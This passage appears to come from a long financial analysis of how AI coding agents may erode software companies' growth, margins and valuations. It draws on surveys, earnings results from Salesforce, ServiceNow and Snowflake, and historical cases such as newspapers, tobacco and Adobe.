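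However, cheaper models don't guarantee the vendor a smaller bill. If the cost per task falls by 90% and customers' agents carry out 20 times as many tasks, the vendor pays twice as much. A vendor that sells unlimited AI use for a fixed fee takes on that risk, which is one reason so many now sell credits. Gupta notes that a vendor can also profit from credits when the underlying models get cheaper, by leaving the number of credits in a subscription unchanged and keeping the difference. That works until a competitor offers more for the same money.

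Of the threats to software profits, model costs are the easiest to see in a company's accounts and probably the least likely to ruin the company. Companies in many industries earn good profits with gross margins well below 86%. But investors valued software companies as businesses with almost no cost per user, and they will pay less for businesses whose costs rise with every request.

### A smaller market or a different owner

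Goldman's Gabriela Borges thought it possible that new companies would take most of the growth in a larger software market. Existing vendors' sales could then grow much more slowly than the market. Suppose these vendors have 90% of a $100 billion market that grows by 10% a year for ten years, reaching $259 billion. If their share falls to 45%, their sales rise from $90 billion to $117 billion, or only 2.6% a year. Their shareholders would miss out on most of the growth they had paid for.

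The table sorts the threats by where the vendor's lost money goes and how the loss would enter a valuation.

| Threat | Who gets the money | Main effect on today's vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Customers build their own tools | Customers, AI companies and hosting providers | Lower growth, and lower chances of survival for makers of narrow tools |
| New competitors | Rivals, and customers through lower prices | Lower growth and margins |
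| Fewer seats | Customers, unless the vendor recovers it through usage fees | Lower growth while the cuts last |
| A general agent replaces the application's screens | AI companies, or a cheaper database | Lower growth and prices, and lower chances of survival if the data is easy to move |
| Model costs | AI companies and cloud providers | Lower margins |

Businesses can end up spending less on applications when they build their own tools, need fewer user licenses or buy from vendors in a price war. Some of that money moves elsewhere, since a company that replaces a subscription with its own tool still pays for a model, hosting and upkeep. An investor who owned shares in every software and AI company would lose little from such transfers, but one who owned only software companies would bear the full loss.

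These effects also differ in how long they slow growth. A 30% cut in seats spread over ten years takes about 3.5 percentage points off yearly growth during that period. If the cuts ended before 2036, profits would be lower in every later year, but Goldman's "long-term growth" would be unchanged. Losing six points of gross margin would likewise lower profits without slowing their growth afterward. Competition from customers and start-ups could continue for as long as agents keep improving, so it gives investors a better reason to lower the growth rate they assume for the 2040s.

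### Which products are most exposed?

Klotz sorts business applications by how complex they are, how closely they must fit one company, and how many rules they must follow. The table's last column gives his judgement of how strongly AI shifts the choice from buying software towards building it.

| Type of application | Examples | Complexity | Fit to one company | Compliance | Shift towards building |
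|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commodity utilities | Simple dashboards, basic workflow tools | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Differentiating custom applications | A company's own customer-facing features | Low to medium | High | Low to medium | High |
| Regulated standard applications | Health records, financial reporting | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Mission-critical systems of record | Core accounting, core banking | High | Medium to high | High | Very low |

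A system of record is software that holds a company's authoritative data, such as its accounts or customer records. An error in one can stop a bank from paying out money, so few managers would replace it to save on subscriptions. Nobody has tested Klotz's categories on actual purchases, but Malo and colleagues' search for open-source alternatives gives them some support. All six alternatives they found for Screen Studio, a narrow screen-recording tool, appeared after coding agents arrived, as did four of the five for Smallpdf, which edits and converts PDF files.

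Vendors may lose less to the custom applications than the table implies. Companies build these applications to do things that standard packages can't, so a new one often replaces a spreadsheet or a consultant's project rather than a software subscription.

Systems of record are also less safe than they look in the table, which covers only the choice between buying and building. Salesforce would be very hard to rebuild, but it sells seats to salespeople, who can now reach their records through Claude. Klotz himself expects customers to keep the core system and build their own modules around it. Vendors have long grown by selling more modules to existing customers, so a product can be very likely to survive until 2040 and still have poor growth prospects.

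The most exposed products do one narrow job, hold little data that customers would find hard to move, face few regulations and charge per user. The best protected are those whose vendor has data nobody else has or is legally responsible for a result, and whose income doesn't depend on the number of users.

Data infrastructure fits the last description well. Snowflake, which stores and analyses companies' data, sells credits that customers use up as they run queries, and the credits now cover AI work too. It earns more when an agent runs a thousand queries where an analyst ran ten. Of the 14 cloud and data platforms in Gupta's sample, 12 charge for AI mainly by use. These platforms still face price competition, and customers with large AI bills will look for queries to cut.

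Demand for security software may rise as well. Every agent with access to a company's systems needs an identity, permissions and monitoring, and SAP warns of "shadow agents" that get around existing defences. Companies that write more of their own software also have more code to check. Anthropic and other AI developers sell tools that check code, which is why security shares fell in February. But cautious customers may not want to rely solely on the company that supplies their agents to monitor them.

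## Has AI yet reduced what software companies sell?

Between 2022 and 2025, US businesses put a growing share of their software investment into packaged software, even as AI was making it easier to write their own. Packaged software, which vendors sell ready-made to many customers, rose from 46.3% to 49.6% of private software investment, according to figures Malo and colleagues took from the US national accounts. Software that companies wrote for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. The rest is custom software, which outside firms write for a single client, so its share must have fallen from 39.7% to 37.1%. If AI took work from anyone in those years, these outside firms are more likely to have lost it than vendors of packaged software.

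The national accounts would be slow to show customers building their own tools, though. Statisticians value in-house software by what companies pay their developers, so a team that uses agents to build three times as many tools adds no more to the total than before unless its pay rises. The shares are also based on current dollars, so a vendor's price increase counts as growth. The figures end in 2025, the year coding agents arrived, and so predate Anthropic's launch of Cowork.

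### What buyers report

Surveys can pick up decisions that the national accounts miss. In May and early June 2026, the consulting firm McKinsey asked people whose organisations regularly use AI whether they had built software instead of buying it. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, report that 32% had decided against buying at least one product or feature because they could build it with coding agents. The share was 41% at technology companies but under 20% at insurers and public bodies. (Some of these groups are tiny. Only 40 respondents worked in insurance.)

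The 32% shows how common such decisions are, but not how much money they involve. A company with 300 subscriptions that built one small dashboard counts the same as a company that decided against a new finance system. The survey had 1,719 participants from 97 countries, and McKinsey weighted their answers by each country's contribution to world GDP. This weighting doesn't correct for the fact that people who answer surveys about AI may be more enthusiastic about it than their colleagues.

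When a company skips a purchase, the vendor keeps its existing revenue but misses a sale it might otherwise have made, so its growth slows while its sales keep rising. Investors were worried about slower growth, but one missed sale is hard to see in a vendor's accounts.

Nearly half of McKinsey's 92 "high performers", who credit AI with at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit, had skipped a software purchase, compared with 31% of the others. They were also about three times as likely to report that costs had limited their use of coding agents. In a July poll of at least 500 senior US decision-makers, EY (2026) similarly found that many of their organisations were developing custom software in-house, but that a majority of the leaders were reconsidering their approach because of the cost of running AI.

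Developers surveyed by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, reported replacing vendors less often. The survey asked people who build software for their own organisations what the software was for. According to Malo and colleagues, 77.3% of the 13,338 who answered wrote small scripts and 63.0% made internal tools for their team, while only 18.6% were replacing paid vendors. The respondents chose to take part, and a developer may not know which subscriptions the finance department has cancelled. McKinsey's 32% came from a different question put to different people, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show a trend.

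Surveys by companies with a stake in the result need more caution. Retool (2026), which sells a product for building internal tools, surveyed 817 of its own customers and other builders in late 2025, and 35% of teams said they had replaced some function of a SaaS product. Retool's *The build vs. buy shift* gives an example that is more informative than the percentage. ClickUp, which makes productivity software, looked at several AI vendors' tools for its sales and marketing staff and built six of its own instead. The new tools connect to Salesforce, Zendesk and Snowflake, so ClickUp still uses those established products, and the vendors that lost a sale were AI newcomers.

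Malo and colleagues also checked installs through Homebrew, a program many developers use to install software on their Macs. Yearly installs of Postman, a tool for testing connections between programs, rose from 63,350 in 2019 to 139,258 in 2026. Installs of Notion, which combines notes and project planning, rose from 6,140 to 60,782, and its open-source alternative AppFlowy reached only 2.4% of that number. Bruno, a free alternative to Postman, was the exception, growing from almost nothing to 54% of Postman's installs. Bruno was created before ChatGPT was released, so its creation can't be attributed to ChatGPT-era AI, and installs don't measure paid subscriptions. Still, Bruno's growth shows that a free rival can gain many users while the commercial product also grows.

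### More code than software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They combined public activity with Microsoft's internal data on who used which AI tools. They matched each new user of a tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately.

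AI's effect shrank at every step from writing code to publishing a product. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all the tools up to and including agents that work alone.

| What the developer produces | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 |

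People still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to publish. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, so the two are poor substitutes. At that value, even unlimited AI-written code would raise final output by only a limited amount. Better agents could change the estimate by taking over more of the reviewing, and the study came out in May 2026, before that autumn's models.

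The researchers also looked at four application marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. New applications had become more common on most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new applications in their first three months had not risen on any of the four. Either many of the new applications are poor or users haven't found them yet.

This is reassuring for vendors worried about many new start-ups, but less so for vendors worried that their customers will build their own software. The study leaves out internal software and most of what large companies buy. A finance department that builds its own invoice checker has no reason to publish a release or attract outside users.

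The Craft suite, built in 12 days, is an extreme example of code being produced faster than usable software. Seven of its 12 applications imitate Adobe products. By the project's own ratings, the applications range from 38% ready (the AutoCAD counterpart) to 62% ready (the Adobe Illustrator counterpart), with a median of 50%. Its roadmaps label nine of the applications alpha, an early test stage, and the other three pre-alpha. Press coverage was mostly mixed or sceptical, with complaints about missing features and memory use.

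By 12 October, 2,075 people from outside the project had filed bug reports or requests about the suite, and downloads had passed 4.1 million, though that includes automatic updates. But Malo and colleagues found no evidence of cancelled subscriptions. A professional designer would be unwise to trust client files to an unfinished program.

### Where the money for AI comes from

AI companies usually charge businesses by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. In May 2026, Goldman Sachs published a survey of chief information officers, who run companies' IT, on how they paid for tokens. According to 许's *拐点已至！高盛：AI开始真正改写SaaS业绩，赢家与输家名单浮现*, a Chinese account of Goldman's research, 33% of the budget was new money and 66% came from existing budgets. The two largest sources were budgets for staff and application software.

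This is fairly direct evidence that AI takes money that software vendors could have earned, but the amounts may be small. Suppose a company spends 60 million dollars a year on applications and 3 million on tokens. If a third of the token money comes from the application budget, the vendors lose less than 2% of their sales to that customer. If token spending grew tenfold and the same share came from applications, they would lose about 17%.

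In August, Gabriela Borges and Callie Valenti of Goldman Sachs concluded that the second quarter of 2026 might be when AI agents began to have a measurable effect on software companies' businesses. One of their clearest signs of damage was a disclosure by HubSpot, a marketing-software company, that customers were downgrading its core products faster than before, by choosing cheaper versions or paying for fewer seats.

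Agents doing the work of HubSpot's users are one possible cause, but Goldman attributed part of the pressure to changes in how people search. HubSpot has long found customers through search engines, and people who get their answer from an AI system have less reason to click through to a company's website. EverCommerce, which sells software to small service businesses, reported a similar problem. AI can therefore leave a vendor with fewer new customers even if its product is as useful as before.

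Goldman's analysts had also become more negative on Adobe, Intuit and Workday. Adobe faced the same loss of search visitors, along with competition from general AI products such as Google's Gemini, which can generate images. For Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, and Workday, the argument was mainly that companies were trying out many new tools on top of their old systems, taking longer to decide on purchases, and expecting to test the tools for free while the vendor paid for the computing. The analysts forecast that this would weigh on both companies' core businesses, but they were not reporting a loss of customers.

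Early enthusiasm for an AI tool can also fade once customers have to pay for it. On 13 March, Figma began charging for Make, which turns descriptions into working designs. Outside data showed that connections between Make and other AI tools peaked on 1 May and had fallen about 25% by 1 June.

Other software companies gained, evidently in part because customers moved some of their spending from one software company to another. Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for websites and applications, added nearly 2 million developers in the second quarter, compared with 1.5 million in all of 2025. According to Cloudflare, AI agents now account for over half of internet traffic, up from 20% to 30% in 2025. Twilio, which lets programmers add calls and text messages to their products, saw its growth speed up for two quarters in a row, partly because companies were using AI for phone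 calls. Some customers' bills for Microsoft's GitHub doubled from a year earlier after its coding assistant moved to variable pricing in June.

### Salesforce's growth, with and without acquisitions

Salesforce sells many per-user subscriptions for workers whose tasks AI agents can do, so its results are a useful test. Salesforce (2026) reported on 2 December that revenue for the three months to October 2026 rose 13% from a year earlier, to a record $11.6 billion. But $470 million of that came from Informatica, a data-management company it bought in November 2025, after the year-earlier quarter had ended. Without Informatica, revenue grew by about 9%.

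Growth had picked up in Salesforce's applications business, the one AI agents threaten most. Applications revenue rose 9% after adjusting for exchange rates, according to MarketBeat, compared with 7% in the spring quarter, according to Patria.cz's *Silné výsledky Salesforce nestačily, investory znepokojil slabší výhled*. Salesforce's other category, data and platform products, grew 26%, helped by Informatica. A company that was losing seats quickly would struggle to produce those application figures without raising prices or buying other companies. Salesforce had just completed its $3.6 billion purchase of the customer-service company Fin, so some of the improvement may have come from that acquisition.

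Salesforce's growth looks steadier over a full year. The company expects revenue to grow by about 11% in the year to January 2027, excluding currency effects, with slightly more than three points of that from Informatica. The year before, revenue grew 9%, with about one point from Informatica, based on figures Salesforce (2026) published in February. Without Informatica, growth is about 8% in both years. So far, there is no visible sign that agents have slowed Salesforce's growth or that its own AI products have raised it.

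Those AI products are growing fast from a small base. Bookings rose 180% from a year earlier, and customers' use of the credits that pay for some AI services rose almost 150% in one quarter. Salesforce has also set prices for outside agents. Its standard editions now include some capacity for agents that act for one user, while customers pay with credits for agents that work across an organisation. *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that chief executive Marc Benioff called seats "durable".

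Outsiders can't easily tell whether AI has reduced what software companies sell. In May, Salesforce said it would stop giving detailed revenue for individual products and instead report growth for two broad categories, according to The Straits Times' *Salesforce revenue forecast disappoints amid AI disruption fears* (2026). If customers gave up seats in the sales product and spent the same money on Slack, the company's messaging program, the published figures would look the same.

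Salesforce's net income fell slightly, from 2.09 to 2.03 billion dollars, but net income per share rose 13% because of a 25-billion-dollar accelerated share repurchase. The repurchase removed 133 million shares, or 14% of the total, at an average of about 188 dollars each. Goldman had suggested this kind of deal in April as a sign of confidence. Salesforce's long-term debt rose from 10.4 to 39.3 billion dollars in nine months, according to AskTraders, and its quarterly interest bill rose from 67 to 467 million. Free cash flow for the quarter fell by a third.

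#### The forecast that investors disliked

Investors reacted mainly to the forecast for the next quarter. Salesforce expected revenue of 12.14 to 12.29 billion dollars, while analysts had expected 12.34 billion. The middle of Salesforce's range is only 1%, or 125 million dollars, below the analysts' figure, and exchange rates would account for about 50 million of that gap. The forecast implies revenue growth of 8% to 10%, close to the 9% that Salesforce had just achieved without Informatica. Growth including Informatica was 13%, but by the next quarter Informatica will have been part of Salesforce for a year, so both sides of the comparison will include it.

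The same effect explains most of the slowdown Salesforce forecast in contracted revenue due within twelve months. That revenue grew 15%, excluding currency effects, and the company expected growth of about 10% the next quarter. Finance chief Robin Washington attributed about four of the five lost percentage points to Informatica. The remaining point is too small to be strong evidence of AI's effect, especially as early renewals can shift the figure from one quarter to another.

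Salesforce's total contracted revenue was 65.3 billion dollars in October, 10% higher than a year earlier. It had fallen from 72.4 billion at the end of January and 66.3 billion in July, but it usually peaks in January, when many customers have just renewed. Revenue due within twelve months grew 14%, which means that revenue due later grew only about 5% or 6%. This slower growth is hard to reconcile with Benioff's remark that Salesforce had lengthened contracts of all types, although the effect may appear only after the winter renewals.

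Salesforce's shares fell 10.5% during trading on 3 December, according to CNA's *Salesforce tumbles on gloomy outlook, drags down software stocks*, but recovered to close 4.9% lower. *Halber Schaden nach dem Absturz* (2026) gives the closing price as 182.88 dollars. Workday, Autodesk and Intuit each lost more than 5% during the day. Those three companies had published nothing new, so investors were treating Salesforce's forecast as news about the whole industry.

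### ServiceNow and Snowflake

ServiceNow grew faster, but investors reacted even more harshly in October. Its subscription revenue rose 21% to almost 4 billion dollars in the third quarter, but it forecast that growth in contracted revenue due within twelve months would slow from 20.5% to 18.5%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NOW Stock Declines Double Digits After Hours On Earnings Miss* (2026). Analysts had expected 19%. Schneider, Köhler and colleagues report in *US-Softwarekonzern ServiceNow belastet* (2026) that the shares closed 27% lower the next day.

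Half a percentage point of growth in one quarter can't justify a 27% fall in a company's share price. A stock like those in Goldman's high-growth group would fall that much if investors lowered the growth they assume after year ten by 0.9 percentage points. Investors seem to have read the forecast as a hint about the distant future.

ServiceNow gave more ordinary reasons. Some customers had renewed in the third quarter instead of the fourth. The company was also temporarily giving customers extra help with large AI projects and booking that income as services instead of subscriptions. It raised its target for yearly AI contracts in 2026 from $1 billion to $1.7 billion, though its chief executive, Bill McDermott, said faster overall growth from AI was still to come. Citi analyst Tyler Radke didn't expect a clear turnaround before 2027, according to UA.News' *ServiceNow shares fall 24% after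 quarterly report* (2026).

Investors still had grounds for concern. *ServiceNow Guides to Slower Backlog Growth* (finanzen.at, 2026) points out that the company forecast slower growth for its contracts than for its subscription revenue, and that revenue growth usually slows after contract growth does. ServiceNow had also bought the security company Armis and didn't report its growth excluding acquisitions. Acquisition costs helped cut its net earnings per share from 48 to 27 cents.

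Snowflake, which charges for data work by use, did much better. Its third-quarter revenue rose 43%, largely because customers used its platform more, and it raised its forecast for the year. Its shares still fell 5.2% on the day Salesforce's did. On 17 November, Salesforce's shares fell 9.45% even though the company published no new figures, according to *Salesforce Aktie* (2026). A falling share price is therefore weak evidence that a company is losing customers.

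### How long a loss can stay hidden

Multi-year contracts delay the effect of customers' decisions on revenue. Suppose a software vendor sells three-year contracts whose end dates are spread evenly, and from today every customer cuts its seats by 30% when it renews. Revenue falls by only 5% in the first year, because two thirds of customers are still bound by their contracts and the rest renew at different times during the year. The drop reaches the full 30% only in the fourth year.

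New customers and acquisitions can hide even that. In the table, new customers add another $80 million of revenue each year, and the vendor buys a company with $100 million of revenue at the start of the second year.

| Year | Existing customers | New customers | Acquired company | Total, in millions of dollars | Reported growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 80 | 0 | 1,030 | 3% |
| 2 | 850 | 160 | 100 | 1,110 | 8% |
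| 3 | 750 | 240 | 100 | 1,090 | −2% |
| 4 | 700 | 320 | 100 | 1,120 | 3% |

The vendor reports its fastest growth in the second year, when its existing customers cut their spending by more than a tenth. Without the acquisition, its revenue would have fallen by 2%.

Salesforce announced more than ten acquisitions in 2026, according to Mint's *Salesforce stock crashes 11% in pre-market trade despite Q3 earnings beat*, including the marketing-software company Braze, for about 5.7 billion dollars, and Cresta, which sells AI for customer service. Buying such companies may be a sensible way to adapt to AI, but it makes it harder to tell whether the old products are holding up. Investors must first subtract the acquired companies' sales, and few companies publish everything needed to do so. The rating agency S&P lowered Salesforce's credit rating in November, citing its acquisitions and its payments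 to shareholders.

Investors watch contracted revenue closely because it gives an earlier warning than reported revenue. A smaller renewal reduces it on the day the customer signs. But it can mislead in both directions. Early renewals raise it now and slow its growth later, as ServiceNow found. A customer who switches from paying per seat to paying by use may commit to less in advance and end up spending more. Washington said this shift was making Salesforce's figure harder to predict.

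Businesses whose customers can leave easily should show any damage from AI sooner. Fiverr and Upwork are marketplaces where clients hire freelancers, usually for one job at a time. In the second quarter of 2026, Fiverr's active buyers fell 21.9% from a year earlier and its marketplace revenue fell 15.5%, according to Malo and colleagues. Fiverr's managers partly blamed AI. Upwork's active clients fell by only 4.1%. These declines show that AI can quickly reduce demand for some tasks, but both companies sell people's work, so the declines don't show that software subscriptions will fall too.

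Stack Overflow fell even more sharply, from about 113,000 questions a month in 2022 to 986 in September 2026. The decline began well before ChatGPT, and users could leave easily because asking questions was free and they didn't have years of company records stored on the site.

Most large software customers can't leave quickly. If Salesforce's contracts all ran for three years and their end dates were spread evenly, only about a quarter would have come up for renewal between the end of January and the end of October 2026. The other customers would still be paying for seats they ordered before the February sell-off. Salesforce's results for the three months to January 2027 will cover its first full winter of renewals since Anthropic launched Cowork.

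## What happened to companies disrupted in the past?

Goldman's strategists compared software companies with US newspapers in the 2000s and tobacco companies in the 1990s, two industries that had faced similar doubts about their future. They used older cases because a few quarters of results from Salesforce or ServiceNow can't show what AI will do to software over fifteen years.

### Newspapers and tobacco

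US newspaper shares fell by an average of about 95% over five years as readers and advertisers moved to the internet, Ben Snider wrote in Goldman Sachs's March report. An earlier note by Snider, quoted in Yahoo Finance's *Goldman issues a blunt warning to beat-up software stock investors*, gave the same loss but dated it from 2002 to 2009. The annual loss would be about 45% over five years or 35% over seven. Investors who bought after the shares had halved still lost about 90% of their money by the bottom.

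Tobacco companies faced lawsuits over the harm that smoking does, and Snider put the fall in their shares at more than 50% in 1997 and 1998. In April 1997 Philip Morris and RJR Nabisco were discussing a deal to pay as much as 300 billion dollars over 25 years and accept curbs on advertising, according to The Motley Fool's *Fool Plate Special*. In return, the lawsuits would end. Congress never passed the law that this deal needed, but most US states signed a separate one, the Master Settlement Agreement, in November 1998. Tobacco shares stayed under pressure until then, as Zhao (2026) reports in *How pessimistic is Wall Street?*

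In both industries, share prices hit bottom at about the time analysts stopped cutting their earnings forecasts. Newspaper shares hit bottom slightly before the cuts ended.

This pattern is less informative than it sounds. A share price equals the forward P/E times expected earnings, so unless the P/E moves a lot, any share will bottom out when its expected earnings do, whether or not the business is being disrupted. Investors also can't recognise the last cut in forecasts until several quarters have passed without another. If newspaper shares stopped falling in 2009, so did most other US shares, which hit bottom that March after the financial crisis. The recession had also cut advertising budgets, so the timing may owe as much to the economy as to the internet.

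Two cases would prove little even without these problems, especially since Goldman chose them in hindsight. On Goldman Sachs's February podcast, Ryan Hammond said that the team had looked for past periods of disruption risk and found two, both with large price falls. Industries that investors wrongly gave up on are easier to overlook. Hardcore Software's *238. Death of Software. Nah* describes a conference where an audience of technology people was sure that Amazon would put Walmart out of business. Walmart is still one of the world's largest retailers.

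Tobacco is an especially weak comparison because the threat was legal. Cigarette makers could settle much of the litigation for an agreed sum, about 12 billion dollars a year in the 1997 proposal, while smokers kept buying cigarettes. Software companies cannot remove the threat from AI by settling with anyone. Even for tobacco, the agreement removed less uncertainty than Goldman's account suggests, since Philip Morris shares lost more than half their value in 1999 as new lawsuits followed.

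Nick Evans, who runs a technology fund at Polar Capital, makes the same newspaper comparison as Goldman. He expects most software companies to decline as print media did, with exceptions in infrastructure and cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *AI poses existential threat to software, fund manager warns* (2026).

### Software companies that survived the cloud

Many older software companies came through earlier technology shifts well. SAP and Oracle were slow to follow when customers moved to the cloud, but Rick Sherlund told Goldman that their customers' complicated workflows gave the two companies time. Salesforce and Workday had started with small and medium-sized businesses, which had less invested in old systems, and took years to move up to larger customers. SAP and Oracle used those years to build cloud products.

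Sanjay Poonen, a former president of SAP, said the company had to work out whether it could build a cloud product fast enough without disrupting its main one. He compared this to living in an old house while building a new one next door. SAP had also reached a limit on what it could charge per user for its core program, so it bought analytics companies and charged more for the combination.

Adobe's move to subscriptions in 2013 is a good test of Goldman's pattern because Adobe deliberately accepted lower earnings. If a program costs $1,200 to buy or $400 a year to rent, a new customer who rents brings in two thirds less revenue in the first year, and the vendor earns more only after the third. Adobe's net income fell from $833 million in fiscal 2012 to $290 million in fiscal 2013, but its shares rose by more than half during 2013. Investors could see subscriptions growing and knew why profits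 were down, so they didn't wait for earnings to stabilise.

Other companies fared worse. Sherlund's example is the arrival of relational databases in the 1980s and 1990s, which forced vendors to rebuild their products from the ground up. Some that had dominated the market couldn't do it and lost out to Oracle. Hardcore Software lists SAP, Microsoft, Dell and Apple among the survivors of past shifts, and Lotus, Sun and EMC among those that didn't make it. Neither list gives a survival rate, and both rely on names that people still remember. (A company can also disappear without ruining its owners. IBM bought Lotus, and Dell bought EMC.)

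The move to the cloud changed where programs ran and how customers paid, but employees still opened the program and each needed a seat, an arrangement that AI agents threaten. Companies that moved to the cloud late could also copy those that had moved early. Adobe and Autodesk had Salesforce as a model, but almost no listed software companies are built around AI today, according to *Redefining Software for an Outcome-Driven Future*. Sherlund thinks AI resembles relational databases more than the move to mobile phones, which most companies managed by adapting what they had.

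### Winners that today's shareholders don't own

Innovation can reduce existing companies' profits even as it makes the economy richer. Suppose all the companies in an economy earn $100 billion a year. New technology raises total profits by 20% to $120 billion, but companies founded after its arrival earn $30 billion of that. The older companies are left with $90 billion, 10% less than before. An investor who owned every share on the market at the start would still lose, because nobody could yet buy shares in the new companies.

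Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas (2012), in *Displacement risk and asset returns*, modeled how innovation puts existing companies under more competitive pressure and makes older workers' skills less valuable. Much of the gain goes to younger people and the new companies they start. Today's investors would like to insure themselves by trading with those future winners, but they can't make contracts with people who haven't yet entered the economy. This danger, which the researchers call displacement risk, therefore remains even for someone with a perfectly diversified portfolio. Differences in spending between generations of households support the model.

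The model may also explain why fast-growing companies' shares have tended to earn lower returns than cheap "value" shares. Growth companies are more likely to profit from innovation, so their shares partly insure investors against it, and investors accept a lower return as a result. Some investors probably held software shares for this reason. If they now see software companies as victims of innovation, they will want a higher return and pay less for the shares.

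Most people who sold software shares in February 2026 could not buy shares in Anthropic, the company they feared, because it was still private.

In *Technological Innovation*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman (2013) modelled technology that arrives with new equipment and found that existing companies well placed to use it gain while others lose. Workers benefit in their model, but older workers lose out in Gârleanu and colleagues' model, so economists don't agree on who else is harmed.

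#### The stock market before computers spread

*The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (Hobijn and Jovanovic, 2001) applies a similar idea to the 1970s. US shares fell steeply in 1973 and 1974 and stayed low until the early 1980s. The paper argues that investors saw computing coming and realised that existing listed companies weren't ready for it. The companies that would make the most of it joined the market mainly after the mid-1980s. The old companies lost value more than a decade before the new technology displaced what they owned.

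If this is right, share prices can fall long before earnings do, and years of good results after the fall don't show that investors were wrong. But this is hard to confirm from one episode, because oil prices and inflation also jumped in 1973.

Technology leaders of the early 1970s turned out to be poor investments. The Nifty Fifty were about 50 large US companies that investors at the time were willing to buy at almost any price. InternetNews' *Lessons Of History* summarises how they did over the next 25 years, as tracked by the finance professor Jeremy Siegel. All six technology companies in the group (IBM, Xerox, Unisys, Digital Equipment, Polaroid and Kodak) did worse than the S&P 500. Consumer and drug companies tended to do better than the index, including Philip Morris, despite its lawsuits.

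Disruption may not be the main reason the six technology companies' shares did poorly. All six were also expensive, and Polaroid traded at more than 90 times earnings at its peak. Nifty Fifty shares with a P/E above 30 tended to lag the index whatever the company sold, while cheaper ones generally beat it. During the slump, software's forward P/E fell from about 35 to 22, crossing Siegel's dividing line of 30.

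### Measuring displacement company by company

Kakhbod, Kogan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Creative Destruction*, avoided hand-picked cases by studying US listed companies from 1997 to 2019. Creative destruction is the economist Joseph Schumpeter's term for new technology displacing old technology and the companies that depend on it. To measure how exposed each company was, the researchers used AI to summarise the technologies described in its annual reports over five years, both those it sold and those it used internally. They summarised every other company's recent patents in the same way, turned the summaries into lists of numbers and calculated how similar they were. A company's exposure is then:

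exposure = sum over all other companies of (similarity of their patents to its technology × value of those patents relative to their owner's size)

A company scores high if others have recently patented valuable inventions close to what it sells or how it operates. The researchers compared companies in the same sector and year, adjusting for each company's size, profitability and innovation, and for sales growth among similar companies.

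Companies with exposure one standard deviation higher had gross profit growth 10.6% lower over the next year and 29.0% lower over five years. Gross profit is sales minus the direct cost of what the company sold. It grew 15.3% on average over five years, so the gross profit of an otherwise average company with that much extra exposure would have shrunk by about 13%.

One standard deviation is a very large difference, though. In a typical sector and year, the middle half of companies spanned only 0.23 standard deviations, so the table scales the five-year results down to that gap.

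| Outcome after five years | One standard deviation more exposure | 0.23 standard deviations more |
|---|---|---|
| Gross profit | −29.0% | −6.7% |
| Revenue | −30.8% | −7.1% |
| Market share | −31.8% | −7.3% |
| Employment | −23.9% | −5.5% |
| Physical capital | −44.1% | −10.1% |
| Intangible capital | −36.9% | −8.5% |

For most companies, a realistic difference in exposure meant losing about 7% of profits over five years, a gradual decline far milder than the collapse of newspapers.

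The gap in profits was still widening when the study's five-year window ended. It grew by 6.7 percentage points in the second year and by about 4 in each of the next three. Five years of data can't show whether the effect continues after year ten, which matters most for software shares.

Displacement hurt companies more in crowded markets. One standard deviation of extra exposure cut five-year profit growth by about 37% for a company with an unusually large number of close competitors, compared with 33% for a company with an average number. Cheaper code is likely to make software markets more crowded.

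Whole industries showed a different pattern. More exposed industries had no faster or slower productivity growth on average, but the gap between their best and worst companies widened. About 99% of the variation in exposure was also within broad sectors. An investor who sold every software company in February would, on this evidence, have sold many that had little to fear. (The lack of an effect on productivity doesn't contradict Gârleanu and colleagues, since the gains from an invention can go to customers in other industries.)

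The measure fits some famous cases. Kodak was among the most exposed fifth of consumer-goods companies from 2005 until its bankruptcy in 2012, and had ranked about as high in the late 1990s. An investor who sold because of the early score would have been right, but might have waited more than ten years for the bankruptcy. The measure fits Cisco, the network equipment maker, less well. Cisco's share of the Ethernet switch market fell from about 62% in 2013 to 55% in 2017 as software-based alternatives spread, yet its exposure ranked below that of most similar companies throughout.

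Kakhbod and colleagues can show only that exposure and later losses are correlated. As a check, they shuffled the order of each company's technology summaries within the five years, and the correctly timed scores still predicted lower profits. Scores that were three or five years old were much weaker predictors. When they used only similarity and ignored the value of patents, the five-year effect shrank to about 40% of its original size.

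The study fits AI less well than it fits digital cameras because it leaves out trade secrets, unpatented business models and inventions by unlisted companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were private while they developed the tools that frightened investors, and they keep secret much of what they know about training models. A similar study of early 2026 could therefore have missed most of the threat.

### How long could the doubt last?

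If the S&P software index fell for as long as newspaper stocks did, it would go from its October 2025 peak to a bottom between 2030 and 2032. A two-year decline like tobacco's would put the bottom in late 2027. Adobe's investors needed less than a year. These periods vary too widely to rule out much, but they make Goldman's estimate of "at least several quarters" look like a minimum.

Snider thought a lasting recovery would take either more clarity about AI's effect on these businesses, or much lower valuations and fewer investors holding the shares. The second condition was not close to being met in March, when software stocks still cost 29% more relative to expected earnings than the average S&P 500 company.

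Any damage from AI may take longer to appear in software companies' earnings than it did in newspapers', because software customers are tied to multi-year contracts, whereas advertisers could leave a newspaper within weeks. Software earnings had not clearly fallen by late 2026, so investors could not yet act on Goldman's signal.

Software companies have an advantage over newspapers, which could publish online but earned far less from web advertising than they had from print. Software companies can use AI themselves and sell it to their existing customers, which gives the better ones a chance to repeat what SAP and Adobe did.

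But today's software vendors have to adapt to a technology that keeps changing. What companies learned about delivering software over the internet stayed useful for twenty years. A vendor that proves its product can withstand this year's AI agents will have to prove it again with the next ones, and until progress in AI slows, investors will have trouble predicting when the risk will end.

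## Did investors overreact?

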